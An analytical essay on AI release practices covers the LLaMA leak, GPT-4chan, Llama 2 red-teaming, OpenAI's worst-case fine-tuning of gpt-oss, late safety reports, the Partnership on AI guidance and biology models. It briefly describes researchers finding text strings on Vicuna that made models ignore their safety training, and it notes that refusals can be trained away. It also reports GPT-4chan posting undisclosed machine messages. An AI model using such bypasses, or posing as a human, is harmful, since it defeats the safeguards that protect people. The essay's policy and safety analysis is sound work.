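On 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread and that it appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. LLaMA's documentation reported measurements of bias but gave few details of other testing or of steps to prevent abuse. OpenAI had published much more about GPT-4, although it kept the weights private.

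The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what criteria it had used, and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or a restricted environment for researchers on its own computers. This was the letter's best question, because much research on a model's behaviour does not need a copy of the weights. Unapproved users can get into hosted models too, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but the company can then shut them out.

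Some of the letter's evidence was weaker. The senators noted that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to be the recipient's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. This shows that LLaMA lacked safeguards, as expected, since Meta had not trained it to refuse anything. But it is little evidence of how much risk LLaMA added, because a fraudster can write such a note without help and there were already language models that anyone could download.

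### Documented and feared misuse of LLaMA

The senators feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. Three months after the leak, they could document only much milder problems. People had used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its public demonstration of Alpaca after it gave false and troubling answers. For serious abuse, the senators cited sexual deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, and malware and phishing made with ChatGPT, a closed product.

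People may have committed crimes with LLaMA without being detected, because a spammer who runs a model at home leaves no record with Meta, and text is less likely than an image to show which model made it. The same difficulty arose with GPT-2. Still, people have documented large numbers of sexual deepfakes, but not a comparable amount of the machine-written fraud and propaganda that some expected from LLaMA.

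Soon after the leak, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that writing false text was already easy, and that propagandists have more trouble getting people to see it and believe it. LLaMA therefore made propagandists' work only slightly easier. A convincing sexual deepfake, by contrast, once took considerable skill, and it can harm the person in it even if only a few classmates see it. Stable Diffusion removed the need for that skill, which had been the main obstacle to this kind of abuse.

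People who think the leak did more good than harm cite this lack of documented damage and the research that followed. In July 2023, for instance, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, to find strings of text that made models ignore their safety training. Their method required access to Vicuna's weights, but the strings it found often worked on ChatGPT and other closed products too, and the developers of those products could then look for defences. The leak also let hobbyists and small companies work on a strong model that they could not have got by applying.

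This view seems right for LLaMA on the evidence so far, but it slightly overstates what the leak itself contributed. University researchers could have applied to Meta for the weights, so the leak mainly made possible the work done outside universities. The harm was also low partly because the model was weak by later standards. If a model that could help someone make a biological weapon had leaked in the same way, better chatbots on laptops would not have made up for the danger.

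### GPT-4chan and the limits of vetting

Someone had already publicly misused a research language model that had not leaked. In June 2021 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published the weights of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for anyone to download. A year later Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained it further on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He called the result GPT-4chan and let it post more than 30,000 messages on the board without telling users that it was a machine.

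Kilcher also put the new model on Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. People downloaded it more than a thousand times before the company blocked access. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised a statement condemning what he had done, and several hundred researchers signed it. Kilcher treated the project as a prank and doubted that it had hurt anyone, given what people on that board write anyway.

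An application form would probably not have stopped Kilcher. He had a doctorate in the field and a plausible research interest, so a reviewer at Meta might well have approved him. Vetting can establish who applicants are and where they work, but it does not reliably predict what they will do with the weights.

### Why Meta licensed Llama 2 commercially

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and let most companies build products on it. The company reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, far too many to vet carefully. Zuckerberg argued that openness speeds up innovation because more developers can build on a model, and improves safety because more people can find its flaws. Meta also had a business reason. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

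The leak had also weakened the case for a research-only licence. Anyone willing to ignore the terms could already get LLaMA, so the licence mainly restricted companies that obeyed it.

Meta tested LLaMA with standard benchmarks for toxic text, social bias and truthfulness. For Llama 2, it trained a chat version to refuse harmful requests, then had more than 350 people try to get forbidden answers from it, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They worked in rounds, and Meta trained the model further between them. For the smallest model, the number of successful prompts each tester found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Some testers also checked whether the models could help with nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and Meta described their findings as marginal.

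The commercial release got far more safety testing than the research release, even though strangers could get the weights of both. Meta apparently tested LLaMA for the researchers it had approved, but it should have planned for everyone who might obtain the weights.

The new tests still had a large gap because they measured how the chat model behaved as Meta shipped it, and anyone who downloaded it could train the refusals away. Meta also published a version of Llama 2 without the safety training, so an attacker could use that version instead.

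### Testing the worst version before release

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff tried to close this gap. Acting as a hostile group with plenty of money and expertise, they trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then tested it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the resulting study, therefore does not count refusals as a safeguard.

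The altered model did worse in both areas than OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tests, but was no better than the best of them at hacking. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

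This is a much better test for open weights than attacking a chatbot as shipped. It would also suit gated weights, since both Stable Diffusion and LLaMA leaked within about a week. A developer that sends a model's weights to a thousand people could reasonably test the model as if it were publishing the weights.

The estimate has limits. OpenAI was judging its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Its staff could use only the methods and tools of 2025, but the weights will be around for years and attackers will have better tools. They also studied only two kinds of harm. Few developers could match the effort, although Stability AI would not have needed to in 2022. Training Stable Diffusion on a few photographs of a consenting adult would have shown how people would later misuse it.

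Image and video models still need a test of this kind. Wan's developers reported removing inappropriate material from its training data, so the published model may have looked fairly safe. Cui and colleagues still traced two-thirds of the sexual videos on the 4chan board to Wan, because users can train it to produce what its developers left out. Testing for child abuse imagery is also legally difficult in Britain, because generating such an image is a crime there. The British government has moved to let designated bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test models for this imagery, and the charity wants testing both before and after release.

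## ChatGPT and other mass-market products called research previews

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and called it a research preview. ChatGPT was open to the public from the start, unlike Stable Diffusion, which had gone first to approved researchers three months earlier. OpenAI kept the weights private, so it could still change the model or withdraw it. In 2025 Google and OpenAI released new models to large numbers of people under labels such as "experimental", and in some cases they published the safety report weeks later.

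### What the label meant for ChatGPT

Anyone with an OpenAI account could use ChatGPT for free during the preview, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. The "research" was partly OpenAI's own study of what happened when outsiders used ChatGPT, whereas Meta gave LLaMA to outsiders so that they could study the model themselves.

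The label also signaled that the product was unfinished. In its post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, could answer a question phrased one way but not another, and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. A filter blocked or flagged some unsafe content, but OpenAI expected it to miss some and to flag harmless text too.

About a million people signed up for ChatGPT in the first week, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. GPT-3 had a waiting list for 17 months. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI told its staff not to present the release as a product launch, and that some of them worried the company was rushing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, went ahead partly for a commercial reason, because he hoped to beat a competitor to market, and partly to see how ordinary people would use the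 model.

OpenAI published little about how it had tested ChatGPT. In the post, it explained that people ranked alternative answers and that it trained the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. OpenAI said this method had greatly reduced harmful and untruthful output, but gave no figures. The post included a few sample conversations. In one, ChatGPT corrected the premise that Christopher Columbus came to America in 2015, while an earlier model accepted it. The post did not mention outside testers or a system card. Users had no way to know whether OpenAI had done more testing than it described.

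### Access dates and report dates in 2025

By 2025 the large developers usually published a system card or model card with a major release, though not always on the same day.

| Release | Company's description | First public access | Safety report | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | limited release | 2 February | 25 February | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 | research preview | 27 February | 27 February | 0 |
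| Gemini 2.5 Pro | experimental | 25 March | 16 April (short), 28 April (detailed) | 22, 34 |

Deep research is a tool in ChatGPT that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. The word "research" in its name refers to what the tool does, not to the kind of release. OpenAI offered it first to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). It ran on a version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. The blog post *We're in Deep Research* said that releasing the tool without a system card broke the spirit of OpenAI's public commitments. It quoted Miles Brundage, who regretted that OpenAI had not even briefly discussed its attempts to make the tool misbehave.

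A day after the launch, OpenAI added a note saying that it had tested the early version of o3 and rated it a medium risk, and that a system card would follow when Plus subscribers got access. Willison (2025) noted that the card did come out on the day OpenAI began giving the tool to Plus users, who paid $20 a month. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) says the company used the interval for more human and automated testing of certain risks. This was a staged release of sorts, but a high price only limits the number of users and does not show whether a subscriber means harm.

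GPT-4.5 also went first to Pro subscribers and paying developers, and other subscribers were to follow over the next two weeks. OpenAI published the system card on the first day and reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models (OpenAI, 2025). A company can therefore call something a research preview and still publish its tests on time. OpenAI also used the preview to test demand. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), it explained that the model was expensive to run and asked developers for feedback to help it decide whether to keep the model in the API.

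Other labels can have the same effect as "experimental". OpenAI said it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because the model was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan (2025) point out in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI nevertheless advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a safety evaluation. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and had still released no report for it at the end of August.

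### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most advanced model. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google offered the experimental version to paying subscribers and, through its AI Studio site, to developers. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* confirms that all users of the Gemini app had access within days. TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

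On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the report was missing because the model was experimental, though Google had already run safety tests. According to Doshi, the company releases experimental versions in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, then publishes a model card when the production version launches. This explanation is hard to accept for a model that Google had just given to everyone who used its chatbot, though it would have been reasonable for one released to a few thousand testers.

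*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three sets of voluntary commitments that critics said Google had broken. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than existing models. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and results of adversarial testing. In October 2023, Google committed to a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, which asks developers to report publicly on what their systems can do and where they should not be used. In Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain whether outsiders, such as governments, took part in them.

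The news site Transformer argued that these promises covered the model because of Google's own claims about its performance. Google called the suggestion that it had broken them "inaccurate". It has a technical defence, since the wording that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline, and the Seoul promise allows companies to withhold some sensitive information. But a safety report is much less useful once people have been using the model for weeks.

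Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing, or that it might have a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all its users.

Google added detailed results on 28 April. In the version updated on 9 May, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an "alert threshold" for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and it found that the model had not reached that level. It still planned to test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The threshold crossing was probably the most important safety finding about the model, and outsiders seem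 to have learned of it more than a month after launch.

Google also wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. It is unclear from this statement how much of the dangerous-capability testing on 2.5 itself took place before the release.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They argued that calling a public model experimental does not remove the company's obligations. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, with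 dates.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release. The lawmakers' request for dates as well as names was therefore useful, because work the institute did after the release could not have influenced the decision to launch.

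### What company policies require in 2026

Google's current policy makes it harder to argue that a model can be released before testing because it is "experimental." Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before anyone outside Google can use it. It may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. A release to every Gemini user would not plausibly qualify. Later versions need a new assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

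That rule covers when Google tests a model but not when it publishes the results. In 2025 Google promised a detailed technical report only after a model family became generally available, and a model might never reach that stage. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes that the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, so a report tied to general availability would never have been due.

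In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union, where the legal meaning of deployment matters more than what the company calls a release. OpenAI was stricter with GPT-5.6 than it had been with deep research, publishing a full system card while the model was still in a limited preview. This shows that a company can report on a model before most people can use it, though doing so for one launch is weaker than a rule requiring a card on the first day of every preview.

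### Learning from public use

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing increasingly capable systems and using what it learns from each to improve the next. In its 2024 submission to the American government, OpenAI argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. When it launched ChatGPT, it was particularly interested in harmful answers that arose when users weren't trying to provoke them.

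The argument has a sound statistical basis. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations (an invented rate). Testers who read 10,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing a case. In 300,000 conversations, the chance of at least one case rises to 95%, and about three people would get the dangerous advice, compared with about 3,000 people in 300 million conversations.

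So real use can reveal a fault that a laboratory test would miss, but this does not justify opening the model to everybody at once. In the example, the larger release causes a thousand times as much harm and makes the developer only slightly more certain that the fault exists. It would, however, reveal rarer faults and show how the fault affects different kinds of people. A smaller preview would fail to reveal the fault if users did not recognise bad advice or did not report it. For harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence, the length of a trial may matter more than its size.

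OpenAI did learn from public use of its earlier models, and said that lessons from GPT-3 and its programming model Codex had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. In ChatGPT's first week, Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* reported that it sometimes produced misinformation and that people could manipulate it into giving dangerous answers, but OpenAI had already acknowledged both problems on launch day. Learning from public use does not justify leaving a known problem untested.

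The people who supplied this knowledge also bore much of the risk. They got a free and often useful service, and adults could enter a feedback contest for up to $500 in API credits. ChatGPT's users had seen some warnings, but people harmed by someone else's use of it had not agreed to take part. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter to Google, compared experimental releases to a carmaker asking the public to report when the brakes fail. The comparison is a bit unfair to Google, which says it tested Gemini before release, but it is a better criticism of asking the public to take part in an experiment before publishing the test results.

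### Harm without malice

A mass-market chatbot can also harm people when nobody is misusing it. Someone who follows its confident but wrong medical advice hasn't broken any rules, so account bans don't prevent this harm.

OpenAI's post on ChatGPT explains why such errors are hard to remove. The part of training that rewards good answers had no reliable source of truth to check them against. Training the model to be more cautious also made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. The people who ranked answers tended to prefer long ones that looked comprehensive, and these qualities may make an answer seem more trustworthy than it is.

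Later models made fewer errors but still made many. GPT-4.5 gave false answers to 37% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, so its error rate on everyday questions was presumably lower. Deep research gives references that readers can check. Willison, a programmer who admired the tool, warned that references do not help when the tool leaves out something crucial, since a reader cannot easily notice a source that the search never found.

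Users may also rely on a chatbot for comfort. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5's emotional intelligence, suggested using it for coaching, and included among its examples a reply to someone upset about failing a test. A short, seemingly harmless exchange like that is little evidence of how the model would respond to a user in a crisis, or to one who talks to it every night for months.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. Other private plaintiffs have since filed claims involving delusions and suicide.

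OpenAI's tests for deciding whether to release a model focused mainly on other kinds of harm. For deep research, the decision depended on ratings for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. The system card covered false answers and bias separately. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, which had included manipulating a person into harmful acts, from the risks it would assess before release under this framework. Google ran automated tests for content that promotes suicide or contradicts medical consensus, and found fewer violations than in an older Gemini model. Such tests count forbidden answers, so to find out whether people come to harm, a developer would also need to test long conversations with simulated vulnerable users before launch and follow what happens to real ones afterwards.

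## The Partnership on AI's guidance: safety practices set by release type

In October 2023 the Partnership on AI published guidance that matches safety practices to the type of model and how its developer plans to release it. Companies can use labels like "research preview" and "experimental" however they like, but the guidance defines "research release" and lists fewer safety practices for it than for a commercial release of a similar model.

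More than 40 institutions took part in the project, which Madhulika Srikumar led for the Partnership on AI. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* names 15 members of the working group. Eight worked for technology companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rest came from the Partnership itself and from research and policy groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Having companies help write their own practices probably made the practices more realistic, but the group was unlikely to agree on anything those companies would have found very burdensome.

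Partnership on AI (2023) described the guidance as "for voluntary action" at its launch in London, a week before the British government's AI safety summit. The Partnership did not intend the guidance to replace regulation, and developers choose their own categories under it.

### Three types of model and four types of release

A developer who uses the guidance's website first chooses a model type. "Specialised" models do one narrow and fairly harmless job, such as generating music. "Advanced" models include chatbots, image generators, voice imitators, and scientific models in areas where misuse could be serious, such as biology. "Frontier" models are general-purpose and go well beyond the state of the art. If a model falls between two types, the developer should choose the more capable one.

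The developer then chooses a release type. In an open-access release, the public gets the weights. Restricted access means hosted access with limits on use. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release is a restricted release that shares a technique, a demonstration or an altered version of an existing model, so that others can learn from it or build on it. The Partnership gives three questions for identifying one:

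- Is the release meant to show research artefacts, such as demonstrations or fine-tuned versions of existing models?
- Would anyone who wanted to use the model commercially have to do significant extra work first?
- Is the model less capable and less robust than its commercial equivalents?

A single yes is enough. None of the questions is about how many people will get the model or whether they will receive its weights. This is odd, because the Partnership asks less of research releases on the grounds that they reach few people. Its 2024 blog post *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* argued that a release demonstrating a new technique does not need the same guardrails as one that could affect millions of people. ChatGPT could have counted as a demonstration under the first question, yet it had about a million users one week after OpenAI released it as a research preview. It also fits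 the definition of restricted access, which has nearly twice as many guidelines as research release for a model of its type.

There are 22 guidelines in all. The table shows how many apply to each combination.

| Model type | Open access | Restricted access | Research release | Closed development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Frontier | advised against at first | 22 | 13 | 8 |

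These counts are a rough measure of safety work, since some guidelines concern other matters, such as fair pay for the people who label training data. The Partnership gives no list of guidelines for frontier models with open weights. It advises developers to begin with staged and restricted access, and to consider open release once they have shown that their safeguards are adequate.

### How the practices change

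Most guidelines have "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices that go further. The next table compares an open release and a restricted release with the two research releases that matter most for misuse.

| Practice | Advanced, research | Frontier, research | Advanced, open | Frontier, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by outside researchers | no mention | minimum | minimum | minimum |
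| Audit by independent third parties | no mention | recommended | minimum | minimum |
| Licence or terms banning harmful uses | recommended | minimum | minimum | minimum |
| Testing whether retraining can undo the safeguards | minimum | no mention | minimum | no mention |
| Comprehensive cybersecurity from the start of development | minimum | no mention | minimum | minimum |
| Identity or eligibility checks on users | no mention | no mention | no mention | minimum |
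| Reporting critical incidents to regulators | no mention | no mention | minimum | minimum |

The Partnership on AI's guidance does not list external evaluation among the practices for releasing an advanced model for research. For a frontier model released for research, however, the developer should give outsiders enough access, computing power and time to test the model properly before release. A research licence, which is recommended for advanced models, is a minimum practice for frontier models.

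Under the Partnership on AI's guidance, a developer releasing an advanced model for research should test whether someone could remove its safeguards by retraining it, and should have comprehensive cybersecurity from the start of development. Neither practice is listed for research releases of frontier models, which are more capable. The frontier list does include tests for security weaknesses, and red-teaming (attacking the model to find its faults) during development, so a careful developer might do both anyway. But the Partnership meant its practices to become more extensive as models become more capable, so the omissions look like drafting mistakes. They are unfortunate because these two practices matter most if the weights get out. OpenAI's staff did a demanding version of the retraining test on gpt-oss in 2025.

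The specific safeguards for a frontier research release mostly involve documentation. The Partnership recommends that the developer publish a licence, explain the model's intended uses and limitations to people who build on it, and be open about its safeguards. It does not mention vetting applicants for access, which Meta had done for LLaMA earlier that year. The Partnership presumably took some vetting for granted, since it defines a research release as restricted.

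### When the research version is the stronger one

The Partnership describes research artefacts as having limited usefulness, in contrast to "full production models". This description fits many academic releases, such as a small model that demonstrates a new training method. But unreliability is a bigger obstacle for a company than for many people who want to cause harm. Suppose a research model succeeds at a harmful task one time in ten. A company could hardly sell it, but someone who makes 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one success. Those odds are good enough for making a sexual deepfake, because the maker can see immediately which images look real. They would help much less with making a toxin, because each failure uses up time and materials.

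The research version can also be better than the products, as Claude Mythos Preview was when Anthropic gave it to vetted users. A hosted model like that fits most naturally under restricted access, where all 22 guidelines apply. However, one "yes" answer is enough to qualify a model as a research release, so its developer could cite the work still needed before a general sale and choose the 13 guidelines for that type. The guidelines on incident reporting and sharing red-teaming results, among others, would then not apply.

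The guidance would still recommend external evaluation for a frontier model released for research, because the model type depends on capability, not on the purpose of the release. The scheme therefore covers strong research models better than its definition of a research release suggests, as long as the developer admits that the model is a frontier one.

A developer could reasonably disagree about whether a model counts as frontier. A model can qualify if it greatly exceeds the state of the art, uses far more computing power than is normal, shows new abilities to learn by itself, or is allowed by its provider to take actions in the real world. Read literally, the last criterion would now make many ordinary AI agents frontier models, and the Partnership would advise against publishing their weights at first. The state of the art also keeps advancing, so a model that qualified only by exceeding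 it could move to the advanced type within months without becoming any safer.

The Partnership puts high-risk scientific models in the advanced type and describes frontier models as general-purpose. The minimum practices for a specialised biology model released for research would therefore usually not include external evaluation, even if the model could help someone design a pathogen. Its developer could choose to treat it as a frontier model because of its unusual abilities, but is not obliged to.

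### When a restricted release leaks

Developers choose a category according to the release they intend, but a model can become more widely available than they planned, as LLaMA did. LLaMA was competitive with the best models, not far ahead of them, so under the later guidance it would probably have been an advanced research release, with ten guidelines and no external evaluation. The leak then made it more like an open release, for which external evaluation and red-teaming are minimums, but it was too late to do those tests before release.

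In its lists for open models, the Partnership warns that a developer cannot decommission systems that other people build from published weights. It gives no such warning for research releases, but expects the developer of a frontier research model to have criteria for permanently retiring the model. The developer can do this only if researchers use the model on the developer's computers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide from Berkeley, is clearer about when a developer can withdraw a model, and treats a leak like an open release in this respect.

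The guidance has a similar weakness for staged releases. The Partnership tells developers to select the current stage and return to the guidance as their plans progress. This makes sense for a hosted model, but Stability AI sent Stable Diffusion's weights to researchers in its first stage. The weights leaked five days before the second stage, which is when the stricter list for open models would first have applied.

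Adding a question about weights would fix much of this, because a developer who shares an advanced model's weights would then get the list of safety practices for an open release. For a frontier model, the same reasoning would favour keeping the weights private and giving researchers hosted access. This rule would make academic releases slower and more expensive, so it would be sensible to exempt specialised models, and perhaps altered versions of models that anyone can already download.

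### Objections to the guidance

Some people, including Boucher, a blogger with a background in trust and safety, think the Partnership is too cautious. Boucher selected a frontier model with open access on the website and complained that the advice amounted to "don't do that". Boucher doubted that this would make sense in every situation and preferred to let the people who use models decide what safety requires. The guidance contains a partial answer, since the Partnership says open access may become viable as safeguards improve. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also favoured staged release and access for researchers and auditors over publishing the weights of the most capable models.

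Letting users decide does little to protect people who never chose to use the model, such as the targets of deepfakes. But Boucher's complaint does expose a practical problem, because the guidance lists no minimum practices for developers determined to publish a frontier model's weights, although they probably need such a list more than anyone else.

The reliance on licences is another weakness, much of which the Partnership has acknowledged. In its 2024 checklist for open models, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the Partnership noted that usually only the rights holder or an agent can enforce a licence, and that someone would have to pay for enforcement. It also worried that restrictions might push users towards less restricted models, which could be less safe. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends against relying mainly on such licences, partly because bans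 on particular uses conflict with the usual definition of open source. It favours evidence that the developer has tested for problems such as bias and poor security. A gated research release isn't open source, so the conflict with that definition hardly matters, but the preference for testing still applies.

A more basic problem is that developers choose their own category, and a company in a hurry has a reason to choose the one with fewer recommended safety practices. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, not developers, run a system of access tiers based on the user's purpose: learning, exploration or frontier work. A regulator would have less to gain from a lenient classification. But it would have to judge what users intend, which would have been hard with Yannic Kilcher, who made GPT-4chan.

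The Partnership's guidance may also be too light on closed development. It lists no external evaluation guideline for this release type, even for frontier models. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2026, warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development. If so, having few users is not a good enough reason to exclude outside testers.

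### Revisions and use since 2023

The Partnership expected to publish an updated version in spring 2024. Instead, after the public comments, it published separate guidance in July on how developers, hosting sites and others should share responsibility for open models. In November it added checklists for frontier models with restricted access, advanced models with open access, and frontier models in closed development, but none for research releases. The checklist for closed development, also titled Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, makes red-teaming by outside experts a minimum practice, whereas the website only recommends it.

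The guidance has apparently not been revised since July 2024, the date of its latest update note. Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page for the guidance lists nothing after 26 November 2024.

No developer appears to have publicly reported following the guidance. The Partnership planned to publish yearly examples of companies applying it, but the page lists none. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta and vice-chair of the Partnership's board, praised the guidance at its launch, but that does not show that Meta adopted it. Companies carry out many of the practices, such as red-teaming and publishing system cards, but they began doing so before the guidance existed, so it is hard to tell how much difference it made.

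The Partnership has turned to checking what developers disclose after release. Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025) found that developers generally did not share information about their models' effects. It attributed this partly to conflicting incentives, since publishing evidence of harm can bring legal trouble and unwelcome attention from the market. The Partnership's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* examined 13 developers and found that the leaders had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, while the rest had made only limited progress. The report does not separate results for research and commercial releases, so it cannot show whether developers take less care with research models.

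Every list of practices in the guidance, except for closed development, includes publishing a model's "key ingredients", such as its computing power and its approach to training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average developer's transparency score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. The index had introduced new indicators, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

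In September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a voluntary pledge on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which drew on interviews, found that developers often give disclosure a low priority unless it helps customers adopt a product or the law requires it. A research release may have no customers to ask for test results, so unless a law applies, its developer may face little pressure to publish them.

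## Biology models released for science

Biologists often publish their models, with the code and data, so that others can check and extend the work. Universities produce most of these models. Under the Partnership on AI's guidance, a specialised biology model released for research would usually not need external evaluation. Most biology models are harmless, but a few might help someone design a pathogen or toxin that could do far more damage than anything people did with LLaMA or Stable Diffusion.

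### Chatbots and biological design tools

Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that chatbots and biological design tools create different risks. A chatbot can make existing knowledge easier to use by combining many sources, explaining them to beginners, raising points they did not think to ask about, and suggesting why an experiment failed. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. Its chief biologist had a doctorate and written instructions but still could not get an important experiment to work, and tailored advice might have helped. Chatbots are less useful for physical skills, such as handling laboratory equipment.

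A biological design tool is trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences and generates new sequences. Using it takes expertise, and someone still has to make what it designs and test it in a laboratory. Sandbrink therefore expected these tools to help mainly sophisticated groups and governments, by increasing the worst harm those groups and governments could cause. Sandbrink expected chatbots to let more people do what experts could already do.

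This distinction is less clear in 2026. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents may help people choose a design tool, run it and interpret the results. General models can also do some of the design themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models attached to their targets in all five cases.

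A developer who publishes a hard-to-use tool meant for experts can't assume that only experts will ever be able to use it. Developers handled this risk differently in the three releases below.

| | AlphaFold 3 | Evo 2 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | predicts the shapes of molecules | analyses and writes DNA sequences | answers biology questions and runs scientific tools |
| What was released | web server in May 2024, code and weights in November | weights, code and training data in February 2025 | hosted model in April 2026 |
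| Who could use it | anyone, for non-commercial work; only academics could request the weights | anyone | approved organisations |
| Main restriction | non-commercial terms | some viral data left out of training | vetting |
| Safety review before release | developers consulted more than 50 experts | developers assessed the risks and ran tests | OpenAI ran tests and an internal group approved the safeguards (June version) |

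### AlphaFold 3 and commercial interests

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The developers had published the code of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, but they offered AlphaFold 3 only through a free web server for non-commercial use. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, users could run 10 predictions a day at first and 20 later, and had to pick small molecules from a fixed list. At 20 a day, checking 10,000 pairs of proteins would take a laboratory 500 days.

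In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that they could not test the published claims. The fixed list prevented them from testing predictions for new drug-like molecules, one of the paper's central claims. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of how the program works, but the group expected that turning it into working software would take months. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May.

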